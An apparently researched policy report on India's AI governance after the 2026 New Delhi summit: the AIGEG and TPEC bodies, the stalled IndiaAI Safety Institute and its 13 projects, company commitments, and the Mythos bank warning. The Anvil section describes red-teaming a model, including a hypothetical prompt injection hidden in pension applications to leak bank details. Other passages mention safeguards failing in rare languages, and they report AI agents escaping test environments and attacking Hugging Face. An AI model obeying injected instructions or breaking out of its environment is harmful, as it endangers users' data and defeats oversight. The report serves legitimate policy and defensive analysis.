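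So the AIGEG could hold back a safe and effective system to protect jobs. It could also approve a dangerous one, because possible harm is not among the four considerations. AI agents that run a power grid might do well on all four, with plenty of data, skilled engineers, an electricity law and few jobs at stake. An official could raise safety under legal readiness, but would have to stretch the meaning of the term.

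The scheme also sorts uses of AI, but many frontier risks come from what a general-purpose model can do. A model that can write a working cyberattack fits none of the categories until somebody proposes a use for it. MeitY doesn't say whether a ministry or company would have to obey a "defer" decision, and no classification is publicly known.

### The expert committee

TPEC has six places, according to MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026). MeitY's secretary chairs it. The two academic members are Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three places belong to industry bodies: Nasscom for software, the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT) for hardware, and the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which Nasscom founded, for data protection and cybersecurity. MeitY did not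 name their representatives.

Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* calls the committee a "standing expert advisory body". It must provide the main group with expertise, brief it on matters of national importance, follow AI policy abroad and help with diplomacy. It must also provide "inputs on new and emerging capabilities of AI" and identify potential risks and regulatory gaps.

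Those last two duties matter most for frontier safety. They cover any capability and any risk, so biological weapons and loss of control fall within the committee's remit. But MeitY gave the committee no laboratory, no researchers and no right to see a model before release, so it can pass on what its members know but has no means of its own to find out more.

### How a warning would reach a decision

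In an invented case, a foreign company releases a model that anyone can download. A colleague abroad tells Ravindran that it can break into the control software that many Indian electricity companies use. Under the two orders, the warning would travel roughly like this:

1. Ravindran tells TPEC.
2. MeitY's secretary, as chair, puts it on the agenda.
3. The committee agrees on what the model can do and briefs the AIGEG.
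4. The same secretary, as the AIGEG's convener, calls a meeting.
5. The AIGEG asks CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, to alert the electricity companies, and asks the power ministry to make sure they fix the software.

It could fail at the start, because it depends on a member happening to hear about the model. If the industry representatives think the colleague is exaggerating, Ravindran has no test to show them. He would probably take this warning seriously, since he said in June that he was worried about AI models that exploit software flaws. He might take a warning about loss of control less seriously, because he thinks little of the debate on existential risk.

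The secretary handles both the second and the fourth step, which could make the process very fast because a convinced secretary can take the matter straight to the minister. An unconvinced or busy secretary could also stop it twice, and neither order has an emergency procedure or a deadline for a reply. The representative of the National Security Council Secretariat could raise the matter separately, which may be the best safeguard. Even then, the AIGEG would have to persuade the power ministry, which is not a member.

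Ten days after the two orders, the government warned banks about Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had not yet released and that could reportedly find flaws in operating systems and web browsers. It told them to strengthen their defences and share information on threats in real time. Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, discussed the model with senior bankers, the Reserve Bank and CERT-In, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos AI triggers bank security alarm, FM Sitharaman steps in*. OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, dates the warning to 23 April.

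Nobody could expect a ten-day-old committee to lead the response. The finance ministry also had advantages that other ministries might lack, such as a strong regulator and a threat already in the news worldwide. The AIGEG would be most useful if a less famous model threatened hospitals, railways and power stations at the same time, because no ministry would be the obvious one to respond.

### What the two bodies have done since April

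No meeting, guideline or paper from either body is publicly known. They may well have met, since committees of Indian officials often meet without announcing it, and TPEC could have given confidential advice. But the guidelines for companies and the ten-year roadmap are probably unfinished, because guidelines have to be public to be useful and it would be difficult to write a roadmap with industry in secret.

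*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) gives the clearest account of the AIGEG's plans. It reported on 29 April that unnamed officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of language models and chatbots. The framework would limit what AI products may do, provide regulatory sandboxes for testing them, and apply to every company that offers AI in India, including foreign ones.

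This is surprising, because Prasada had told parliament four months earlier that India did not need a general AI law. Officials may have begun to change their minds well before Vaishnaw called for a law in October. But "legal framework" can also mean a clearer set of rules under existing laws. One official told Aryan that AI companies must "comply with domestic laws", which is close to what the founding order already says about guidelines. The report is good evidence that some officials wanted tighter control of AI companies, but it is less clear that they had decided on a new statute.

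Officials also said the group would direct most funding to a few uses of AI in health care, farming and education, and would look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months. The AIGEG has no known budget, so it would presumably have to steer money belonging to the IndiaAI Mission or other ministries. The results would be due between April and October 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure. But there is no public list of the chosen uses, and the group should have one by now if it means to meet those dates.

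As minister, Vaishnaw promised the delayed consultation paper on AI regulation. It is not publicly known whether either body worked on it. If either did, the paper would be the first visible product of their work.

Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras published a white paper on a subject that MeitY had assigned to the AIGEG. According to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), the researchers looked at Indian jobs in fields such as outsourcing, sanitation, law and software. They distinguish jobs where AI does most of the work and a person mainly checks it from jobs where the person still leads. The AIGEG could use this distinction to decide which workers need help first. But the paper came from the university rather than the AIGEG, and it calls for more research on the Indian labour market, so the evidence for the AIGEG's own assessment was probably still limited in late October.

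### How much the summit had to do with it

Both bodies appear to be connected to the summit, since MeitY created them within two months of its close. Ravindran went from chairing the summit's safety group to a seat on TPEC. Abhay Karandikar, who chaired the science group, would have a seat on the AIGEG if he was still the top civil servant for science and technology in April.

But Karandikar's seat comes with his job, and Ravindran had chaired the committee that proposed TPEC, so MeitY would have had good reason to appoint Ravindran even without the summit.

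The orders also contain signs of an older plan. In the TPEC memorandum, MeitY tells the committee to assist the "AI Governance Group". That is the group's name in the Guidelines of November 2025, but MeitY had renamed it in an order dated the same day as the memorandum. An official probably copied the text from the Guidelines or an earlier draft. Both orders also have the file number ET/9/2023. Indian ministries usually include the year they open a file in its number, so this one probably dates from 2023, when the government formed its first advisory group on AI governance.

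Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces the "Economic" in the new name to another source, the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey, which called for an authority to fit AI deployment to "labour realities and social stability". The ministry publishes the survey just before the budget, so even the latest edition came out before the summit. The name's origin in the survey would explain why so many of the AIGEG's duties concern jobs, and why the Chief Economic Adviser, whose office writes the survey, is a member.

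Officials give the same explanation. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group AIGEG* credits the Guidelines and the survey and leaves out the summit. IndiaAI had helped run the summit and had good reason to claim the new group as one of its results, so the omission suggests that the group did not come out of the summit.

The summit could still have affected the date, either by bringing it forward or by delaying it. Ravindran's committee had listed both bodies as short-term tasks in November, but MeitY took five months to create them. It spent most of that time preparing for the summit and may have been too busy to act sooner. Parliament could also have prompted the orders. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) reached both houses on 30 March, two weeks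 before MeitY acted. Timing is therefore as good a reason to credit that report as to credit the summit.

India would very probably have created both bodies without the summit, and MeitY did not make them responsible for the summit's outputs. Neither order mentions the declaration, the Trusted AI Commons or any other output, although the AIGEG could choose to take them on as "national initiatives on AI governance".

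### Who has no seat

Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports public concern that the AIGEG includes no sectoral regulators. Those left out include the Reserve Bank, the Securities and Exchange Board, the telecom and competition regulators, and the Data Protection Board. This is an odd gap for a body whose first duty is to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. The AIGEG might, for example, put loan-advice chatbots in the "pilot" category while the Reserve Bank lets every bank use them.

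IndiaAI came closest to an official reply when it said that regulators will keep their "domain-specific roles". That should reassure a regulator that fears losing power, but it doesn't explain how the AIGEG will find out what regulators know. Some can speak through a parent department, as the securities regulator can through the department of economic affairs and the telecom regulator through the telecom department. But the competition regulator comes under the corporate affairs ministry, which has no seat either.

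There is a reasonable case for keeping regulators off the group. A central bank should be independent of ministers, and regular meetings under a minister whose job includes promoting AI could put pressure on it. The AIGEG could get most of the benefit of having regulators as members by inviting each one when its sector comes up. The order does not forbid this.

TPEC's membership is harder to defend. Its five members from outside the ministry come from two engineering institutes and three industry bodies, one of them founded by another. TPEC has no lawyer, economist, trade unionist or civil society group, and nobody from an organisation that tests frontier models. The committee that wrote the Guidelines was broader and included a technology lawyer and a NITI Aayog official.

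MeitY describes TPEC as a group of carefully chosen experts from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy (News On AIR, *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG*, 2026). A small committee can meet quickly, and industry bodies can call on engineers who know the products. DSCI's knowledge of cybersecurity would be valuable in a case like Mythos. But half the seats belong to associations whose member companies could face new rules if the committee reports a risk or a gap in the law. MeitY set no rule on conflicts of interest, and the committee has no independent safety researcher to challenge the associations' views.

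### A comparison with the copyright committee

Broader membership would not guarantee results, as another government committee shows. The department for industry and internal trade formed a committee on AI and copyright on 28 April 2025. Its members came from that department, MeitY, Nasscom, the legal profession and universities, according to Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*.

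The committee released its first paper on 8 December 2025. The paper proposed giving AI developers a compulsory blanket licence to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. A government-appointed committee would set the royalties, and courts could review them. Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) reports that the department then extended the comment period to 6 February.

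A second paper was to cover whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-generated work. In December an official promised that it would be ready in about two months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that the committee had not prepared it by 4 October.

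Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court issued a decision that departed from the committee's first paper, Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The court held that developing language models would not be economically viable if developers needed licences from many different sources. A slow committee can therefore lose its chance to shape a decision, and AI capabilities may change even faster than copyright law.

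The copyright committee took a little over seven months to publish its first paper. By 6 December, TPEC had existed slightly longer than that and had published no known paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the copyright committee's task was to write a paper for consultation, while TPEC can do its job in private briefings. But the copyright committee had promised a specific paper by a set month, so reporters could see that it was late and ask its members why. Neither TPEC nor the AIGEG has promised anything by a set date. Vaishnaw could change that by setting a deadline for the first list of uses to deploy, pilot or defer.

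## The IndiaAI Safety Institute after the summit

Britain's 2023 summit produced a permanent body for testing AI models, but India's 2026 summit did not. India had announced a safety institute a year before the New Delhi summit, and nearly eight months after the summit a senior official was still talking about formally setting it up. The 13 research projects meant to be the institute's first work exist, but the IndiaAI Mission chose all of them before the summit opened.

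### The design and the date

MeitY planned the institute as a hub housed in the IndiaAI Mission, with universities, research institutes and companies joining as spokes by taking on safety projects. A researcher in Jodhpur, for example, would keep her university job while doing part of the institute's work. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the institute as virtual, with separate cells for different tasks. The institute's research was to use Indian data and suit India's languages and social conditions. MeitY did not mention any power to inspect a company's model or delay its release.

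Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's official statement, *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published the next day, confirms the date. The institute was a small part of the announcement, which was mostly about GPUs and plans for an Indian language model. Ray mistakenly dates the institute to March 2024, probably because the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission that month.

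Six weeks before the announcement, the opposition MP Derek O'Brien had asked in the Rajya Sabha whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would select its members. Jitin Prasada's written reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covers GPUs, fellowships and 27 planned data laboratories but answers neither question. Prasada said that the government had held a consultation on the institute's framework, scope and operating model. The institute was therefore still under discussion nine months after Ray's date.

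### Whether the institute exists

Official descriptions since then have contradicted each other:

- **July 2025:** The government had invited expressions of interest in setting up the institute, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. On 30 July parliament heard that India had already established it, as The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026* reports.
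- **November 2025:** The AI Governance Guidelines called it "recently established".
- **February 2026:** The government's backgrounder said India "is establishing" it.
- **March 2026:** New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already working to build safety and trust.
- **July 2026:** A government release said it had been set up, according to a digest by the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep.
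- **October 2026:** Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add safety projects after the institute's formal constitution.

Shrivastava made his remark at a trade conference in New Delhi on 7 October, and Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported it. His version is the most believable, because he helps run the programme that houses the institute and had no reason to make it sound less finished than it was. The other officials were not necessarily being dishonest. If the institute is just a network of projects, and so another name for a grant programme, they could say it had been "set up" as soon as the projects started.

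By the time of the summit, India had a name and a design for the institute, a call for partners and 13 projects. By early December 2026, no founding order was public, and the institute had no publicly known director, staff or premises. MeitY has not explained the delay. Paperwork alone can't account for it, because the ministry created TPEC with a short order in April.

### The summit's agenda

The summit was an obvious occasion for the government to open the IndiaAI Safety Institute. A few months beforehand, Ray pointed out that the institute was "notably absent so far from the agenda", although she expected some of the 13 projects to give demonstrations.

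The New Delhi Declaration, which avoids the word "safety", did not give the IndiaAI Safety Institute a role. The institute would have been a natural host for the Trusted AI Commons, but public accounts of the Commons do not name it as the host. One plausible reason is that the organisers had chosen "impact" as their theme and did not want to draw attention to a safety body. A simpler explanation is that the institute did not yet have much work to show.

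### The 13 projects

The mission chose the projects in two rounds. News On AIR (2024) reported the first eight in October 2024. The mission opened a second call on 10 December 2024 and received more than 400 proposals from universities, startups, research organisations and civil society. A committee from several sectors assessed them, and MeitY announced five winners on 7 October 2025, according to Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

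| Subject | Run by | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur | 1 |
| Synthetic data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee | 1 |
| Reducing bias in health care systems | NIT Raipur | 1 |
| Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Mindgraph | 1 |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
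| Tools to assess fairness (Nishpaksh) | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
| Toolkit for auditing algorithms (ParakhAI) | Civic Data Labs | 1 |
| Transparency and risk tests for language models (Track-LLM) | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
| Deepfake detection and governance (Saakshya) | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | 2 |
| Detecting deepfakes and forged signatures (AI Vishleshak) | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic services | 2 |
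| Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur | 2 |
| Gender bias in farming chatbots | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | 2 |
| Penetration testing of language models (Anvil) | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | 2 |

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, is a partner in three of the projects. This could be useful, because a standards body can turn a research tool into a test that government buyers ask for.

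MeitY has not published what each project costs. The money for all of them comes from the mission's five-year safety allocation of 20.46 crore rupees, and the institute has no budget line of its own. The mission's budget table, which the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reproduced in March, lists 102.69 crore for overheads and contingencies, five times the safety allocation.

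The dates when work began are not public, and the official lists include titles and applicants but no results. University teams often publish papers without a ministry announcing them, so some results may be in journals. The mission could still easily put every paper and tool on one page, which would be more useful than another press release to anyone trying to judge the programme.

The institute had 13 projects in October 2025, before the summit, and 13 in October 2026, so the summit did not add any.

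### Making a model forget at IIT Jodhpur

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example because someone has withdrawn consent or the data is wrong or harmful. Ray calls IIT Jodhpur's project a unique contribution to the field.

F is the data the model should forget, and R is the rest of its training data. The ideal result is the model the developers would have got by training on R alone. They can produce it by retraining from scratch, but for a large generative model that may take months and a great deal of computing. So they look for a change to the existing model that takes less time and computing and brings it close to the ideal one.

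A common method is to train the model a little more with a different goal. Ordinary training lowers the loss, L, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its data. For unlearning, the developers minimise

L(R) − λL(F)

The first term keeps the model good at predicting R. The minus sign before the second term rewards the model for getting worse at F, and λ sets how strongly. The model still remembers F if λ is too small, but if λ is too large, it forgets related things it should know or starts writing nonsense. To prevent this damage, developers often cap the second term or stop training early.

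Suppose a hospital trained a chatbot on 10,000 patient letters, and a patient then withdraws permission for the 12 letters about her. After unlearning, the developers ask the chatbot for her diagnosis in many ways, and check that it still answers ordinary medical questions correctly. Then they compare the loss on her 12 letters with the loss on similar letters that were not in the training data. A much lower loss on hers means the model still retains information from them. A much higher loss is also a problem, because an attacker can infer from it that somebody tried to remove them.

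The hardest problem is that a model can stop repeating information without losing it. A little further training on related text sometimes brings the information back, so a convincing test has to include such retraining. MeitY's project lists do not describe IIT Jodhpur's method or how well it resists attempts to recover the information.

### Attacking a language model with Anvil

In penetration testing, the owner of a system pays someone to attack it and report the weaknesses. Testers of ordinary software look for faults in the code, but an attack on a language model can be plain text, which makes it easy to try and hard to rule out.

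A tool like Anvil would typically start with a library of attacks. Some are direct requests for forbidden information, some are requests disguised as fiction or translated into another language, and some are instructions hidden in a document that the model has to read. The tool sends each attack several times because a model's answers vary, and then a person or a second model marks which attempts worked. The success rate is the share of attempts that worked.

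In a hypothetical example, a state pension office wants a chatbot to summarise applications. A tester hides a line in each of 200 applications telling the chatbot to reveal another pensioner's bank details, and 14 of these attacks succeed (7 percent). The developer blocks the chatbot's access to other people's records and repeats the test, and two attacks still succeed. The office should not launch the chatbot with a 1 percent failure rate, since a thief can submit as many applications as he likes. Even a rate of zero would only show that the chatbot resisted the attacks tested.

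### Are any of the projects about frontier safety?

Most of the projects are about bias, privacy, explainability and deepfakes. These are real problems in India, and the forensic office in Himachal Pradesh could presumably use a better detector of forged signatures. None of the 13 titles refers to weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

Unlearning and penetration testing come closest to addressing dangerous misuse. Researchers elsewhere have tried using unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and IIT Jodhpur could try the same. But unlearning requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can only do it on Indian models or foreign ones that anyone can download. Anvil could test whether a user can talk a model out of refusing dangerous requests. That would show how strong the safeguards are, but not how much harm the model could do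 once they fail, which requires a separate and more difficult test.

The second call allowed frontier work, since its themes included risk assessment and stress testing as well as watermarking, ethical frameworks and deepfake detection. Three of the five winners work on deepfakes or other forgeries. More than 400 proposals are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee turned down frontier projects or nobody proposed a good one.

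### Has India produced a safety benchmark?

At the same conference in October, Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". Business Standard reports that he also said no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India. Vatsa's institute is involved in two of the 13 projects.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong if safety includes bias, as it does throughout the mission's programme. A group around Nihar Sahoo and Pushpak Bhattacharyya at IIT Bombay has published two bias benchmarks. IndiBias, from 2024, uses pairs of sentences in English and Hindi to check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotype about caste, religion or gender than to its opposite. BharatBBQ, from 2025, tests models with questions in eight languages. A typical item is a short story that mentions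 two job applicants from different castes without revealing who got the job. A model is biased if it picks one anyway and keeps picking the same caste.

Vatsa could fairly reply that neither is fully independent, because both sets of questions build on American benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, which the researchers adapted and extended for India. He may also have meant safety in the narrower sense of dangerous capabilities and loss of control. If so, he is probably right, because no Indian benchmark of that kind is in wide use.

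The mission had already funded work on a partial answer. Exactly a year before Vatsa spoke, MeitY announced the Digital Futures Lab and Karya project, which is supposed to produce a public benchmark for gender bias in language models that advise farmers. Such a benchmark might compare the advice a model gives for a man and a woman who own identical plots, to check whether the woman gets worse information about loans or machinery. Neither speaker is reported to have mentioned the benchmark, which may not have been ready by October.

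### A network or a staffed centre

The case for a network starts with India's diversity. Vajiram & Ravi's *Designing India’s AI Safety Institute*, an exam-preparation site's summary of a March 2025 opinion article in The Hindu, argues that biased or inaccurate AI is especially harmful in India because of the country's many languages, inequality and uneven digital literacy. Partnerships with universities, startups and government departments should help researchers notice problems that a single office in Delhi would miss. For example, a team at NIT Raipur can work with nearby hospitals, and the forensic service in Himachal Pradesh can try a detector on its own cases.

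A network is also cheap and quick to start, because the researchers already have jobs and laboratories. The government doesn't have to compete with AI companies for staff. These are good arguments for using a network to study bias, where 13 teams can work on 13 problems without talking to each other much.

The institute's present network is poorly suited to testing new models. Suppose a foreign company offers India one week with an unreleased model, on condition that nobody outside the test sees the results. A staffed institute could have five engineers with signed confidentiality agreements ready to start immediately. With the present network, someone at MeitY would have to choose a university, negotiate a contract and find available researchers, and the company would probably have released the model by then.

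Indian calls for this kind of testing grew in the second half of 2026. In August, the Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) called frontier AI a systemic operational and geopolitical risk and argued that India should build up its ability to evaluate models. After AI agents broke out of their test environments, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent checks and tiered rules on access. The request is notable because Ravindran has little patience with talk of existential risk. Three days later, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described a renewed debate over independent testing and binding oversight.

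*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, a Hindustan Times opinion article of 1 October 2026, assumes that India does not have one. It defines safety institutes as bodies that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it, and it warns that if India waits, other countries will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. Supporters of the network could use that warning too, since Indian universities are well placed to write tests that foreign institutes would not think of. But someone still has to run those tests on each new model and take the results to the government.

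The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a hub-and-spoke design also calls for a central office. India has funded the spokes but left out most of the hub. A central office could end up with vacant posts and with staff who copy foreign tests because those are the ones available. Keeping the university projects would make such copying less likely.

A modest hub of twenty people, at an assumed 40 lakh rupees (four million) each a year, would cost 8 crore annually, or 40 crore over five years. That is about twice the mission's whole safety allocation but only 0.4 percent of its total budget. The staff could begin with models that anyone can download, using some of the idle subsidised GPUs. For closed models, they would need agreements with the companies, which the institute is poorly placed to sign because it does not formally exist.

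## Frontier AI risk in Indian policy since the summit

The New Delhi Declaration left out the word "safety", and none of the promises companies made at the summit were about severe risks. By October 2026, the minister who had hosted the companies wanted a law on the risks of AI. The main shocks between the summit and then came from abroad, and Indian officials talked about cyberattacks more than any other severe risk.

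### What the companies promised

Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, while The Asia Group names eleven: the foreign companies Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The companies made two promises, neither of which concerns severe risk.

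A news agency report in ThePrint, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), gives the fullest public wording of the commitments. Under the first, companies will publish statistics from "anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data" by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. "Taxonomized" means sorted into categories, such as types of work. A company might report that a fifth of its Indian users' conversations were about software and a twentieth about farming. MeitY wanted such figures for policy on jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The figures would not show whether a company's model could help someone attack a power grid.

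The second promise is to test how well AI works "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts". Each company chooses its own tools, benchmarks and AI systems, and will also work with local organisations on tests for neglected languages. A company could arguably do most of this with a school exam translated into Hindi and Bengali. Bhatia and colleagues explain that this would be a poor test because health questions translated from English, for example, may leave out what Indians need to ask about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. They also note that some languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark.

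This promise could have covered severe risks, but it is about good performance for users, so a company can keep it without testing its model's safeguards in different languages. Safeguards often work less well in languages that are rare in a model's training data. For example, a model might refuse a tester's request for help with a nerve agent in English, then answer the same request in Santali.

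Nobody is responsible for checking. The Asia Group expects companies to report through an existing international scheme, described in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD publishes reports that organisations write themselves and submit when they like. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 were to feed into its next review. The scheme builds on a G7 code of conduct that covers weapons and cyberattacks, so it goes further than what India asked of companies. Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to do the testing, because companies that open their models to outsiders can still choose who gets access.

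Neither the companies nor MeitY are publicly known to have reported on the commitments, but the companies have until the Geneva summit. Anthropic came closest to starting when it announced at the summit that it would develop tests for Indian conditions with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, the courtroom project. It had also been publishing statistics on how people use its models since early 2025, so the first commitment required little new work from it.

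All seven foreign companies had promised more in Seoul in 2024. They agreed to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below it. That promise still stood after the New Delhi summit, but the four Indian developers had not signed in Seoul, and the summit was an easy opportunity to ask them for the same promise. Their models were well behind the frontier, so the missing promise was not dangerous in February. It will matter more if government spending brings them closer to the frontier.

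Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments was "a good sign" and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements on safety. His assessment is generous, because the companies did not agree to any next step on safety.

### Frontier safety outside the main programme

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, told Nolan that people had discussed national security risks and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

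Some of that discussion took place at side events in New Delhi held by AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings on frontier safety that began around the Paris summit. The events came too late to influence the declaration, which was nearly final before the summit opened. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, concludes that safety "was not a core summit theme".

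Side events can still produce useful contacts. An Indian cybersecurity official who met a British model tester in February would know whom to call in April, when a frontier model first alarmed the Indian government. This may have happened, but public accounts of India's response don't mention it.

### Mythos and the banks

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. The Indian government warned banks about the model the same month.

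According to an August column in Business Standard, the United States imposed export controls in June on two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access to both models. Less than two weeks later, it restored access for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, after strengthening its safeguards and agreeing to work more closely with US authorities.

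At the summit, "access" mostly meant a fair share of AI's benefits for poorer countries, but after June it also meant being able to defend their own systems. Suppose an American bank and an Indian bank run the same payment software. The American bank uses Mythos to find a flaw on Monday and fixes it on Tuesday. The Indian bank has no access to Mythos and learns of the flaw when the software maker announces it two weeks later. During those two weeks, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it to break into the Indian bank but not the American one.

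The Reserve Bank also addressed AI in its *Financial Stability Report*, identifying it as a new form of operational risk, the column says. Operational risk is the risk of losses from failed systems, human error or outside events, rather than unpaid loans. A cyberattack on one bank becomes a threat to the whole financial system if many banks use the same software and have to shut down together, or if it stops the Unified Payments Interface, the network Indians use for instant payments.

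Of the concerns about frontier AI that Indian institutions took up in 2026, this is probably the most firmly established. Unlike TPEC, the Reserve Bank has inspectors and can give orders to the banks it supervises. But its concern is limited to AI as an operational risk, a category that also includes faulty loan-scoring software. The columnist, rather than the Reserve Bank, connects this risk to frontier models. A banking supervisor also has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

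### How the government came round to a law

The government had begun to change its public position by June, before Vaishnaw made the October statements that got the most attention. In June he told the news agency PTI that the information technology law long predated the rapid rise of AI, and that India might need a new legal framework. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, had still wanted to avoid new law in December, but on 3 July he went a little further than Vaishnaw and said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

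Krishnan explained that existing rules had coped with the first problems, such as deepfakes, but might not be enough for what came next. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, places Krishnan's remarks in the context of worldwide worries about disinformation and cyber threats. The Pioneer does not quote either official on a particular model or incident.

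Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, was more specific at the trade conference in New Delhi on 7 October. Business Standard reports that he cited Mythos and the attacks by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. He said these incidents showed a dire need for regulation and guardrails.

If AI agents launch a cyberattack that nobody told them to, it raises two frontier AI concerns at once, cybersecurity and loss of control. An attack by AI agents could harm India even if the target were elsewhere. For example, if an attacker replaced a popular model on a model-sharing platform with a doctored copy, a hospital in Pune could download and run it.

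Shrivastava also objected to the United States and China settling AI safety rules between themselves. In late September, President Xi Jinping had visited Washington and agreed with President Trump to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. India has a practical interest in joining such a channel, because if AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and Washington told only Beijing, CERT-In might learn of it only from news reports. India would have a stronger case for joining if it had a working safety institute to represent it.

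The next day Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper. According to The New Indian Express, he said it would focus on safety, "the most important point", and then spoke at length about deepfakes. He said the paper would also cover cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills. He said law alone could not regulate AI, so India needed a "techno-legal solution", meaning technical tools as well as rules.

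He also said that industry had to take "the primary responsibility" for these risks. This makes sense up to a point, because developers know their models best and are the only ones who can change them. But a company that discovers a dangerous ability just before a release has a strong reason to play it down. Someone outside the company needs to be able to check, and India still had no institution ready to do so.

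Vaishnaw said on 23 October, at a conference held by the broadcaster NDTV, that AI's risks now called for a law. According to EconoTimes, he also urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI, and said that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the industries adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. Shared evaluation principles could be an important step for frontier safety if they cover dangerous abilities as well as accuracy and bias.

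### The late consultation paper

Vaishnaw's deadline of 8 November had already passed when Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper placed this in the context of global concerns about AI and encryption, which keeps bank transfers and government messages secret. An AI model that found a faster way to break widely used encryption would threaten the secrecy of both.

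The ministry's reason is plausible. A paper based on the models available in early October could look out of date by December, and officials may not want to ask the public about risks they have just started to reconsider.

Improvement in AI models is still a poor reason for a long delay, because models will keep improving and MeitY could give the same explanation every month. A consultation paper only has to ask questions, and one could be what to do about the newest models. MeitY could also avoid much of the rewriting by basing its proposals on what a model can do. For example, a duty that applied to any model able to find unknown flaws in widely used software would cover next year's models without naming them.

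The paper may also have been delayed simply because officials had too little time to write it. On 8 October Vaishnaw said "I'll request the department to come out with" the paper, which suggests that his officials had not yet started writing. A month was very little time for a first official paper on such a broad subject. The government's committee on AI and copyright was also months late with its second paper. MeitY's explanation could therefore be true without being the main reason for the delay.

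### Severe risks and deepfakes

Indian officials talking about AI safety often mention severe risks and everyday harms in the same sentence. The table separates their known 2026 statements on each.

| Date | Speaker or body | Severe risks | Deepfakes and harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Government warning to banks | Cyberattacks that use models like Mythos | None known |
| 3 July | Krishnan | None quoted | Deepfakes and other synthetic content |
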